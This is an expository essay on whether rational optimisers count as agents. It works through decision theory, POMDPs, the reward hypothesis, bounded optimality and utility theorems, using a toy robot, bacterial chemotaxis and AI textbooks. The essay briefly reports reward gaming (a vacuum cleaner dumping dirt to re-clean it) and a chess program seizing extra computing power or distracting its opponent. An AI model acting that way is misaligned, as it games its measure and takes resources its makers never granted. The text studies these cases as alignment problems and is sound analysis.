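# Is a Rational Optimiser an Agent? Agency in Artificial and Biological Systems

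## The question and the cases it is tested on

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists draw the boundary in different places. Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers usually work with the rational agent, a system that chooses the action with the highest expected value on a given measure. Many biologists, and some philosophers, reserve the word for systems that have something at stake, so that events can go well or badly for them by their own standard. A chess program closely fits the economists' notion, yet nothing seems to go badly for it when it loses. A bacterium doesn't calculate expected values, but these biologists still count it as an agent.

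### One choice, two systems

Suppose a program steers a small robot through a tank of water. Its designer has set the scores at 10 points for reaching a patch of sugar, minus 30 for entering a patch of toxin, and zero for staying away. A sensor picks up a trace that could come from either patch, and the program estimates from past readings that the chance of sugar is 80 per cent. Approaching is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average, more than the zero for staying away, so the robot approaches. If the chance of sugar were 70 per cent, the average would be −2, and the robot would stay away.

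Bacteria in the gut face a similar choice. Other gut microbes excrete indole, a compound that slows bacterial growth, and *Salmonella* swims away from it when it is pure. Human faeces contain plenty of indole, but also nutrients such as the amino acid serine. In *Navigating contradictions in enteric chemotactic stimuli*, Franco, Gentry-Lear and colleagues (2025) released liquefied faeces through a fine glass capillary among swimming *Salmonella* and filmed the response. Over five minutes the bacteria gathered round the source, while a mutant strain that cannot respond to chemical signals stayed scattered. When the team used known compounds in place of faeces, serine and other attractants overrode the repulsion, and the level of indole controlled the strength of the attraction. One receptor protein, Tsr, detects both serine and indole, so some of the weighing of good signs against bad happens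 at a single kind of molecule. The team argues that this benefits the bacteria by helping them find places with fewer competitors.

How near does a bacterium come to the best choice on its evidence? Biophysicists have measured this for a simpler task, in which *E. coli* climbs a gradient of an attractant, and their results look contradictory at first. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021) reports that the cells climb at 66 ± 5 per cent of the theoretical limit. But according to *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), a typical cell gets orders of magnitude less information than physics allows, and Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, gives the share that cells use as about one per cent. The two figures have different yardsticks. The 66 per cent is a fraction of the speed a cell could reach with the information it has already taken in;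 the one per cent compares what it takes in with what is there to take. A bacterium makes fairly good use of poor evidence. With better evidence it would do better: *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), a commentary on this research, notes that an ideal cell would drift up the gradient a few times faster. So "best on the evidence" means little until someone has said which evidence counts and what the score is. (Here the score is speed up the gradient, and the biophysicists chose it.)

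If behaviour is the only test of agency, the program lacks nothing. David Poole and Alan Mackworth apply that test in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening section of a standard AI textbook, where they write that an agent "is judged solely by how it acts". But if the designer swaps the two numbers, the robot will head for the toxin as competently as it used to head for the sugar, and reaching it will do the robot no harm. Nobody can do the same to the bacterium, because although a geneticist might breed a strain that seeks out pure indole, the indole would still slow its growth. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) bases a general claim on this kind of difference, that organisms, including bacteria, pursue goals of their own, while an algorithm's goals always come from someone outside it.

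A defender of the program can accept this difference but deny that it matters. The difference lies in where the scoring came from and what happens after a mistake, and it is not obvious why either should determine whether the robot *acted* when it turned towards the trace. The biologist answers that only the designer can succeed or fail, because the robot has no stake in the outcome, and that anything that cannot succeed or fail on its own account is a tool. Much of the dispute is about whether that last step holds.

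### The basic vocabulary

The same terms describe both the robot and the bacterium. The *environment* is everything outside the system that can affect it or be affected by it, which here means the tank or the gut. An *observation* is what reaches the system from the environment, such as a sensor reading or molecules binding to a receptor. An *action* is what the system does in response, such as running a motor or changing the rotation of a flagellum. The *policy* is the rule that maps the system's observations to its actions. The robot's policy is a calculation and the bacterium's is a chain of chemical reactions, and neither system needs to know its policy to have one. A *goal* is an outcome that the system's behaviour tends towards, or that someone has set for the system.

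*Incomplete information* means that the observations don't determine the state of the environment, as when a trace could be sugar or toxin. Even the best available choice can then result in poisoning. This is why AI researchers judge rationality by what a system can expect. It is also why Russell and Norvig (1995), after saying in *Artificial Intelligence* that a rational agent "does the right thing", immediately ask how and when an observer should evaluate its success.

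A *norm* is a standard by which a state or an action counts as better or worse. Anyone can apply a norm to anything. A judge could mark falling leaves for elegance, but a leaf with a low mark would not be worse off. Writers on biological agency use *norm of a system* in a stronger sense, to mean a standard by which things are better or worse for that system. The robot's scoring rule is a norm, but it is disputed whether it is a norm of the robot.

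### Three questions that people run together

Is optimising sufficient for agency? If so, any system whose behaviour scores best, or nearly best, on some measure, given its options and information, is an agent. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that it is not sufficient. It claims that a genuine agent must be governed by norms, not merely evaluated against them, and concludes that systems built on optimisation cannot meet this condition and are therefore sophisticated instruments.

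A different question is whether agency requires optimising. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) ties agency to deliberation, which means modelling the world, comparing the consequences of the available actions and selecting the one that best advances one's goals. On this view, agency includes something close to optimising. Jaeger, by contrast, holds that natural agency needs neither cognition nor intention. The measurements on *E. coli* imply that if an agent had to use all the information within its physical reach, bacteria would not be agents, and presumably neither would people.

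Researchers also differ on whether agency is a fact about a system or a way of describing it. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, another section of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth treat purpose as a modelling assumption. A modeller may treat a drug-sniffing dog as having goals in one application, and a dog as part of the environment in another. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, lean towards treating agency as a fact about the system. They compare a sponge larva swimming towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner looking for dust with a grain of sand tossed about by a current. They argue that the paths may look alike, but only the larva and the vacuum use outside input and internal resources to accomplish a task. They also treat agency as a matter of degree, with a profile across several capacities, including representation, planning and learning.

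Most combinations of these answers are possible. One person can hold that optimising is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so that an efficient thermostat and a muddled human are both agents. Another can hold that it is necessary but not sufficient, because an agent must also have goals of its own. If agency is only a way of describing things, then asking whether optimising is sufficient becomes asking when the description is worth using. People go wrong when they switch between these positions mid-argument, for instance by showing that talk of "wanting" helps to predict a machine and concluding that the machine has met every condition for being an agent.

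### Six test cases

A theory of agency should give a verdict on each of six cases, and each one makes trouble for somebody.

The rock seems clearly not to be an agent, yet it rolls into a valley and ends up as low as the slope allows, so an observer who scores it on lowness will find that it does very well. A broad definition can also count it as an agent. The first edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calls an agent "something that acts in an environment" and gives the wind and gravity as examples. The book then puts agents without preferences in a group called nature, so excluding the rock depends on requiring preferences. A thermostat meets that requirement. It senses, acts, and keeps a room near a set temperature, which Poole and Mackworth describe as a preference embedded in the device. It is hard to name something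 the thermostat lacks without also excluding things that one would want to count as agents.

The game-playing program AlphaZero is the purest optimiser of the six cases. It learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, and Chai and Railton report its developers' finding that it improved as they removed human input. It discovered its own moves but did not choose what counts as winning, and it is hard to say whether that keeps such a capable system from being an agent.

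The bacterium shows the opposite pattern. It has no nervous system, its "decisions" are chemistry, and it does not use most of the information available to it. But it makes its own parts and can die, and on the biological view this gives its swimming a purpose. Anyone who accepts it as an agent has to explain why its chemistry qualifies when the thermostat's mechanism does not.

Any theory of agency that excludes humans is wrong. Humans are still a difficult case, because they do not reliably choose what is best by any measure they would accept, and because, as Chai and Railton point out, they revise their ultimate goals as well as their plans. Evolution and upbringing also gave them many of those goals, so an argument that machines are not agents because something else gave them their goals must avoid excluding humans too.

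The last case is the language-model agent, which combines a language model (a program trained to continue text) with the memory, tools and repeated steps that let it carry out tasks on a computer. It is unclear whether to assess the model alone or the whole system. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines a software agent by its working state, goals, persistent memory and a generator of policies. On that definition, a bare language model with no memory between uses is not an agent, but the assembled system may be. In most deployments, though, the system acts under the authority of a principal, the person or organisation it works for. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) calls this being an "agent-for" somebody, pursuing a purpose that is meaningful to someone else. Such systems nevertheless form subgoals that no one has spelled out, and they describe their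 actions in the language that people use for their own reasons.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers and biologists both say that agents are autonomous, but they mean different things by the word. For engineers, it concerns supervision. *Agents Situated in Environments* defines an autonomous agent as one that acts in the world without human intervention. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which an agent is autonomous when nobody retains authority over its pursuit of its goals. The origin of the goals makes no difference, so a system counts as autonomous even if its builder wrote all of its goals and then gave up all control over it. Because this kind of autonomy is a relation between the system and other parties, a system can gain or lose it without changing internally.

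In the biological sense, a system is autonomous if its organisation sustains itself through its own activity. A cell makes proteins and fats that form and maintain its membrane, and the membrane maintains the conditions the cell needs to make more of them. This kind of autonomy does not depend on freedom from supervision, so bacteria in a laboratory vessel are fully autonomous even though a technician controls their food and temperature and can kill them at any moment. A space probe that keeps working after losing contact with Earth is autonomous only in the engineering sense. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* sets aside the origin of goals, which Jaeger treats as central. He accepts that an algorithm can select among tasks without direct human intervention, but denies that this gives it goals of its own.

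### Purpose as feedback, and the split that followed

One early attempt to cover machines and organisms with a single account came out of anti-aircraft research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to this work. Wiener and Bigelow had noticed that a steering mechanism that corrects too strongly swings more and more widely until it is out of control. David Bates recounts that they asked Rosenblueth whether human physiology had a similar disorder, and he knew of one. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, can sit still, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more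 as it nears his mouth, and the water spills.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) turned the parallel into a definition. It began with behaviour, meaning any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, because its orderly movement is not directed to any final condition. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow kept the old word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal continually corrects the movement. A target-seeking torpedo and an amoeba following a stimulus both behave this way, while a cat does something more when it runs to where the mouse is going to be.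 By the same reasoning, a thermostat has a purpose and a rock does not. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague but also called the torpedo *intrinsically* purposeful, so it was already an open question in 1943 whether purpose is a fact about an object or a way of describing it.

Their method, as they acknowledged, left out the internal organisation of the thing under study. They knew that organisms and machines differ inside, but the differences they listed were mostly of material and mechanism, such as proteins against metal and slow nerves against fast circuits, and they wrote that no difference in kind had appeared so far. Later theorists of biology looked for one in internal organisation. In the 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, meaning that they produce their own components, and Jaeger follows them in locating the difference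 between living and non-living matter in organisation rather than composition. The philosopher Hans Jonas made a more radical complaint. According to Sachs (2023), in *Naturalized Teleology*, Jonas held that cybernetics, the science of feedback and control that grew from the 1943 paper, had failed to explain purpose, and that we know purpose is real from lived experience, not from scientific explanation. The later theorists did not break completely with cybernetics, since Maturana was himself a cyberneticist.

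AI and economics continued to judge agents from the outside and refined how they score them. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes the AI agent as a blend of older notions, taking adaptation from the biological notion and a degree of independence from the social one. Engineering papers now often set aside whether such a system is an agent in the philosophers' sense. That paper does so openly, and *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) adopts a definition that requires no mental representations because whether software can have full agency remains in dispute. The resulting category is very inclusive. The current list of agents in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* includes worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, robots, humans, companies and countries.

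## How artificial intelligence defines a rational agent

Most students of AI learn what an agent is from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program receives keystrokes and writes files. *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli drawn from the book, also counts thermostats as agents. Rationality is a further condition, so an agent in this sense may be useless at what it does.

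### The definition, part by part

An agent is rational if, for any sequence of percepts, it picks the action with the best expected score on its performance measure, given those percepts and its built-in knowledge. The fourth edition of the textbook keeps this definition, and Desai and Riedl (2026) use it as their starting point for present-day software in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*.

The *percept sequence* is the complete history of what the agent has perceived, and the *agent function* assigns an action to every possible sequence. Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. A simple agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other one. In principle, someone could write out any agent function as a table, but the table would be enormous. Even this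 toy world has four possible percepts, which give over a million sequences of length ten. A physical system therefore needs a compact *agent program* to produce the same behaviour. On this definition, rationality depends only on whether the entries in the table are right, not on how the program arrives at them.

*Built-in knowledge* is what the agent has before its first percept, such as the vacuum cleaner's map of the two squares. Animals get theirs from evolution, and relying on it too heavily makes them fragile. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, then checks the burrow before pulling the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again. She will repeat this dozens of times without changing her plan. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies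 on its designer's knowledge rather than its own percepts, a sense of autonomy that concerns neither supervision nor self-maintenance. A vacuum cleaner can learn where dirt tends to appear and correct its designer's beliefs about dirt, but the designer still determines how it is scored. Agents built on language models begin with far more knowledge than the vacuum cleaner, and Desai and Riedl suggest treating the vast amount of data behind such a model as built-in knowledge.

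The *performance measure* scores the sequence of states that the environment goes through. Russell and Norvig insist on scoring the environment because an agent that scored its own opinion of its performance could get a perfect score by deluding itself. Usually a designer writes the measure, and it is easy to write a bad one. A vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up does best by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Even when the measure is sensible, its details affect whether an agent counts as rational. If each clean square earns a point at each time step, the simple cleaner described above is rational. If the designer then deducts a point for every move, the same behaviour becomes irrational, because the cleaner keeps moving between two clean squares. Two observers who use different measures can therefore disagree about whether a machine is rational even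 if neither is mistaken about how it works.

Rationality depends on *expected* outcomes, so a rational action can still turn out badly. In Russell and Norvig's example, a man sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, starts to cross, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. His decision to cross was rational even though it led to his death. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking may reach the other side unharmed but has acted irrationally, since looking first would have improved the odds with almost no effort. A rational agent therefore gathers useful evidence when it is easy to get.

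### Choosing when the evidence is incomplete

Decision theory turns this into arithmetic. The agent starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives to each possible state of the world before the evidence comes in. It also needs to know how likely each signal would be in each state. *Bayes' rule* combines the two:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) ÷ P(signal)

The *expected utility* of an action is the average value of its outcomes across all states, weighted by the probability of each state. The rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

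The robot in the tank now has a smaller penalty for toxin. Reaching food is worth +10, reaching toxin −20, and staying put 0. Food and toxin are equally likely at the start, so the prior for food is 0.5. The sensor reads "food" 80 per cent of the time when there is food and "toxin" 80 per cent of the time when there is toxin.

Without the sensor, approaching has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the robot stays where it is. With the sensor, the chance of a "food" reading caused by food is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of one caused by toxin is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A "food" reading therefore raises the probability of food from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. By the same reasoning, a "toxin" reading lowers it to 0.2.

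| Sensor reading | How often it occurs | Probability of food | Value of approaching | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | – | 0.5 | −5 | Stay (0) |
| "Food" | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4 | Approach (+4) |
| "Toxin" | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14 | Stay (0) |

With the sensor, the robot averages 4 points in half of the cases and gets nothing in the other half, for an overall average of 2. Without it, the best average it can get is 0. The signal is worth the difference of 2 points, so a rational agent should accept a deduction of up to 2 points to receive it.

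A signal has value only if it can change what the agent does. Approaching is worthwhile for the robot only when the probability of food exceeds two thirds. A perfect sensor would be worth 5. A sensor that is 60 per cent accurate carries information but is worth nothing, because even a "food" reading leaves the probability at 0.6, so the robot would stay put whatever the reading.

### Decisions that stretch over time

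Real agents choose repeatedly, and what they do now affects both the world and what they will see next. The standard model of this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means the agent receives observations that may not reveal the state. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, and three functions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. O(o | s′, a) is the probability of then observing o. R(s, a) is the reward. The model usually also includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

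Since the agent cannot see the state, it works from a *belief* b, which gives a probability to each state. After every action and observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The belief sums up everything in the percept sequence that matters for the choice. The value of having a given belief is then the best the agent can do from there, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the beliefs it may hold next:

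V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Suppose the robot can take at most two sensor readings, each of which deducts 1 point, and doesn't discount future rewards. If the first reading indicates food, the robot could approach at once and expect 4 points. If it takes a second reading, there is a 68 per cent chance that this also indicates food, which raises the probability of food to about 0.94 and the value of approaching to about 8.2. If the second reading indicates toxin, the probability of food falls back to 0.5 and the robot stays where it is. Taking the second reading therefore has an expected value of 0.68 × 8.2, or about 5.6, which leaves 4.6 after the deduction and is better than 4. If the first reading indicates toxin, a second isn't worth taking, because even a food reading would only bring the probability back to 0.5. The best plan is to take one reading, take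 another only if the first indicates food, and approach only if both readings indicate food. This plan is worth 1.3 points after deductions, compared with 1 point for a single reading. The robot doesn't need curiosity to gather this information, because the values assigned to food and toxin give it enough reason to do so.

### Where the numbers come from

Somebody has to specify the +10 and the −20, because neither Bayes' rule nor sensing can supply them. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) states that the utility function is external to both the agent and its environment, and that it defines the problem the designer has to solve. The agent may contain a representation of the function, but it doesn't have to.

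In *reinforcement learning*, the system receives a reward after each step, and training adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9, 10 points that arrive two steps from now are worth 8.1. The system doesn't need to know the probabilities beforehand. A robot that approached many times after each kind of reading would average about +4 after "food" and −14 after "toxin", and it could learn the right policy from those averages without applying Bayes' rule.

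How much can a designer express this way? Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. Its starting point is a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. These preferences must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and also a further condition about time. Putting the same first step t in front of any history h may add a fixed amount to its value and rescale it by a fixed factor, but may do nothing else:

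u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is its discount, which can differ from step to step. Many ordinary goals satisfy the condition, but a goal such as "visit the food patch exactly once" does not. Under this goal, a history is worth 1 if it contains exactly one visit and 0 otherwise. Histories with no visits and with two visits are both worth 0, so the formula requires them to remain equally good when one more visit is added at the start. But the added visit turns only the history with no visits into a success. Designers usually fix this by including a count of earlier visits in the observations, so that they can reward the first visit and penalise the second.

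Abel and colleagues (2021) considered a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learner, Bob. Alice might specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of the paths Bob might take. Abel and colleagues showed that each kind of specification includes tasks that no reward depending only on the present state and action can express. Suppose, for example, that there are two rooms, and Alice will accept only "turn left in both" or "turn right in both". If both of these policies earn the maximum from either room, then left and right must be equally good in each room, so turning left in one and right in the other also earns the maximum. Alice cannot reward consistency unless Bob's state includes a record of his earlier turn. The reward hypothesis therefore depends heavily on how much of the past the designer includes in the state.

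Neither result is about whether the goal belongs to the learner. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that in practice the relevant preferences often come from a designer, who may observe more than the learner does and may express them through demonstrations or rankings instead of numbers. The learner pursues the reward regardless of whose preferences it reflects. Whether a goal supplied by a designer can ever become the learner's own is a separate dispute.

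Designers also make mistakes in specifying objectives. Desai and Riedl describe the textbook's "standard model" of AI, in which programmers set the objective and the machine pursues it. A chess program that can perceive only the board and move only the pieces will try to win within the rules. If it has a wider range of actions, distracting the opponent or seizing extra computing power may also raise its chance of winning. These actions would be rational given the program's objective, but its makers would object to them. Researchers call the gap between what people want and the objective they specify the *value alignment problem*.

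### What a real machine can compute

The definition so far requires the best action at every moment, without accounting for the time needed to compute it. Russell and Subramanian argue that perfectly rational agents therefore do not exist in any nontrivial environment. A chess program, for example, could find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and under tournament rules the program would lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian use the term *calculative rationality* for programs like this, which eventually return what would have been the right choice when the computation began.

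It seems natural to have the agent decide how long to think. But deciding how long to think is itself a computation, it also takes time, and Russell and Subramanian point out that it is often harder than the original problem. Their solution is to stop grading individual actions and grade whole programs. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if, of all the programs that its machine could run, it has the one with the highest expected utility over the environments it may face. In symbols, if M is the machine, L(M) the set of programs it can run, and V the expected utility of running program l on M in environments **E**, the bounded-optimal program is

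l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), for l in L(M)

Unlike a perfectly rational agent, such a program must exist on any real computer, because a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs and at least one of them must score best. However, it may be hard to find.

Russell and Subramanian find the best program for some simple cases, which they illustrate with a machine that reads the addresses on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. In one example, the machine has three procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and produces a decision worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the most valuable procedure that will finish in time, so with 6 seconds available it runs the second. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, the third procedure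 has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the second procedure alone has a higher expected value of 0.25, as does running all three in order and acting on the best result available at the deadline.

Simple creatures can meet this standard more easily than they can meet perfect rationality. A bacterium would only have to match the best that a cell of its size and chemistry could do, and a quick chemical rule might pass where an ideal reasoner in the same cell would be too slow. But someone still has to supply the utility function before "best program" has any meaning.

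### Goal-directedness as a broken symmetry

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, start from the same decision theory. In the classical account, they write, an agent is something that can make choices, and it is rational if it acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and maximises expected utility. They relax the requirement to maximise, since real systems only approximate the maximum, and they hold that agency requires more than maximising.

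Their definition rests on three "pillars", each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system and the changes it can make with them. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. *Intelligence* covers knowledge, learning and reasoning. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment, which they define in terms of symmetry. A goal-directed agent breaks an existing symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing does this, since the rules would equally allow a program that tries just as hard to lose.

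The robot in the tank estimates an 80 per cent chance of food, and the prior and the accuracy of the sensor determine the right estimate. Its scores have no right answer, and the designer can swap them without changing the estimate. This is why Bengio and colleagues say that having a goal involves an arbitrary choice between that goal and its opposite, and that an agent needs a persistent internal state to track which one it is pursuing.

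They draw the line differently from the textbook. On their account, a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, but one that artificially gives double weight to one category is. A language model trained only to match the distribution of human text has no goals either. It usually acquires them through later training on human feedback, and a surrounding program can also give it goals by writing them into its input. They draw the line here because they want to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. They hope that removing goal-directedness will remove most of the danger of losing control of it.

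By Russell and Norvig's definition, though, the Scientist AI could easily be a rational agent, if its action is printing a probability and its performance measure is a score for accuracy. Bengio and colleagues would answer that scoring accuracy doesn't favour any outcome in the world over another, and that training for accuracy follows naturally from making observations. That seems right about the outputs, but somebody still chose the questions and decided that accurate answers were worth having. A more serious problem is that Bengio and colleagues call a system agentic if it can make such choices, yet in their chess example the developers decided that winning was good.

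### A definition or an assumption

Wong raises a more basic objection in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), saying that the textbook begins from an "entirely undefended premise" that artificial systems are agents. He separates two questions. The first is which parts of a system's behaviour are things it does and which merely happen to it, as when a knee jerks under a doctor's hammer. The second is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly skipped the second question because nobody doubts that healthy adults are agents, but for a machine it has to come first. A sceptic can say that a program "plays" chess only in the way that a volcano "destroys" a village, and a table of percepts and actions would not prove the sceptic wrong.

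Computer scientists have long known about this weakness. *What is an Agent?* repeats Carl Hewitt's remark that the question embarrasses researchers on agent-based computing. It suggests that the lack of an agreed definition may hardly matter if people are building useful applications. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* takes its title from a worry its writers often heard from friends, that agents sounded just like programs.

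Russell and Norvig intend the concept of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. They say one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Russell and Subramanian likewise describe an agent as a physical entity that we *wish* to view in terms of its perceptions and actions. They don't specify how an agent works inside, and they see this as a benefit because it allows for systems that do the right thing without planning or reasoning.

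This defence of the textbook works. An engineer can specify sensors, actions and a score for an automated taxi without first settling whether the taxi acts. But the defence also means that nobody can cite the definition as evidence that the taxi does act. If "agent" only marks a useful way to analyse a system, proving that a program is rational, or bounded-optimal, does not help answer Wong's question.

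People do make that slide outside the laboratory. Desai and Riedl, who hold that software agents are tools without agency, cite a 2022 case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline refused to pay and argued before a civil tribunal that it was not liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument.

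## What a utility function does and does not say about a system

The textbook's method is to start with a performance measure and find the action that scores best on it. Decision theorists have also worked backwards, from a system's choices to a measure that would account for them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that consistent preferences yield a utility function. The further inference, that anything with a utility function wants something and is therefore an agent, is much weaker than it looks.

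### From consistent preferences to numbers

The theorem concerns preferences between *lotteries*, each of which gives a probability to every possible outcome. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.) Write X ≽ Y when the system likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y when it strictly prefers X, which means that X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the four axioms like this:

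- *Completeness*: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides does not reverse a preference.
- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. No outcome is so bad that the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

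A system's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome o, such that

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o)

where p_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X.

For the robot in the tank, food is the best outcome and toxin the worst, so we can set their utilities to 1 and 0. The utility of staying put is then the chance of food in the gamble between food and toxin that the robot ranks equal to staying. With scores of +10 for food, −20 for toxin and 0 for staying, that chance is two-thirds, so staying has a utility of 2/3.

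In this example a designer had already written scores into the program, but the theorem does not require them. It shows that if a system's preferences satisfy the axioms, a utility function can represent them. If a bacterium's choices between gambles satisfied the axioms, an observer could build a utility function for it in the same way, and the cell would not have to contain the number 2/3 or anything that computes an average. This also makes "maximise your expected utility" odd advice, because a system that satisfies the axioms already maximises it, and one that violates them has no such function to maximise.

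Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage derived them along with the utilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his framework, the system chooses between *acts*, each of which leads to an outcome in every possible state of the world. Suppose the robot can win a prize by betting either that the patch is food or that it is toxin. If it bets on food whatever the prize is, it treats food as more probable. Savage used a longer list of axioms to derive a probability P for states and a utility u for outcomes, such that the system prefers one act to another exactly when that act has the higher expected utility under P. An observer can then credit the system with beliefs as well as desires, though both are only numbers that fit its preferences.

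### A scale without a zero

The preferences determine u only up to scale and shift. If u represents them, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. For example, replacing the robot's original scores u with 2u + 3 makes food worth 23, toxin −37 and staying put 3. After a "food" reading, approaching is now worth 0.8 × 23 − 0.2 × 37 = 11 and staying put is worth 3, compared with 4 and 0 before. The robot still makes the same choice after every reading. The ratio between gaps also stays the same, as it does when temperatures are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. On both of the robot's scales, the gap between toxin and staying put is twice the gap between staying put and food.

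The 0 for staying put is an arbitrary choice of where to start counting. If the designer adds 30 to every score, toxin gets +10, and if she instead subtracts 30, food gets −20, but the robot still swims towards food in both cases. Utility therefore ranks outcomes as better or worse than each other without marking any of them as good or bad. Anyone who thinks that a poison is bad for a bacterium, and not merely worse for it than sugar, needs some other basis for the zero point. One candidate is viability, the range of conditions within which the organism continues to exist.

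In reinforcement learning, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change behaviour if the system can affect how long its task lasts. Suppose the robot loses 1 point at every step and gains 5 points for docking, which ends the task. It can dock in 3 steps, and the task ends after 10 steps even if it hasn't docked. Docking as soon as possible is worth −3 + 5 = 2, and docking on the last step is worth −10 + 5 = −5. If the reward at every step is raised by 2, docking early is worth 3 + 5 = 8 and docking late is worth 10 + 5 = 15, so the robot delays docking for as long as it can. This does not contradict the theorem, because the change adds 6 points to the short history and 20 to the long one. If all histories had the same length, or all ran forever with the same discount factor below 1, each would gain the same amount and the robot's behaviour would stay the same.

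The sign of the reward matters here because the robot collects 0 after the task is over. It hurries because −1 per step is less than that 0, which is also a convention. Its hurrying is therefore not evidence that the lost point per step is a kind of discomfort it tries to end.

### Any behaviour maximises something

An observer often has only a system's behaviour to go on, and then a utility function is far too easy to find. Let h be the history of everything the system has observed and done, and let a be its next action. Define

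U(h, a) = 1 if the system's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximises U perfectly. The same construction makes AlphaZero, a bacterium and a thermostat perfect maximisers. It also works for a rock, if its movements count as actions, and for a robot whose motors twitch at random, once someone has recorded the twitches.

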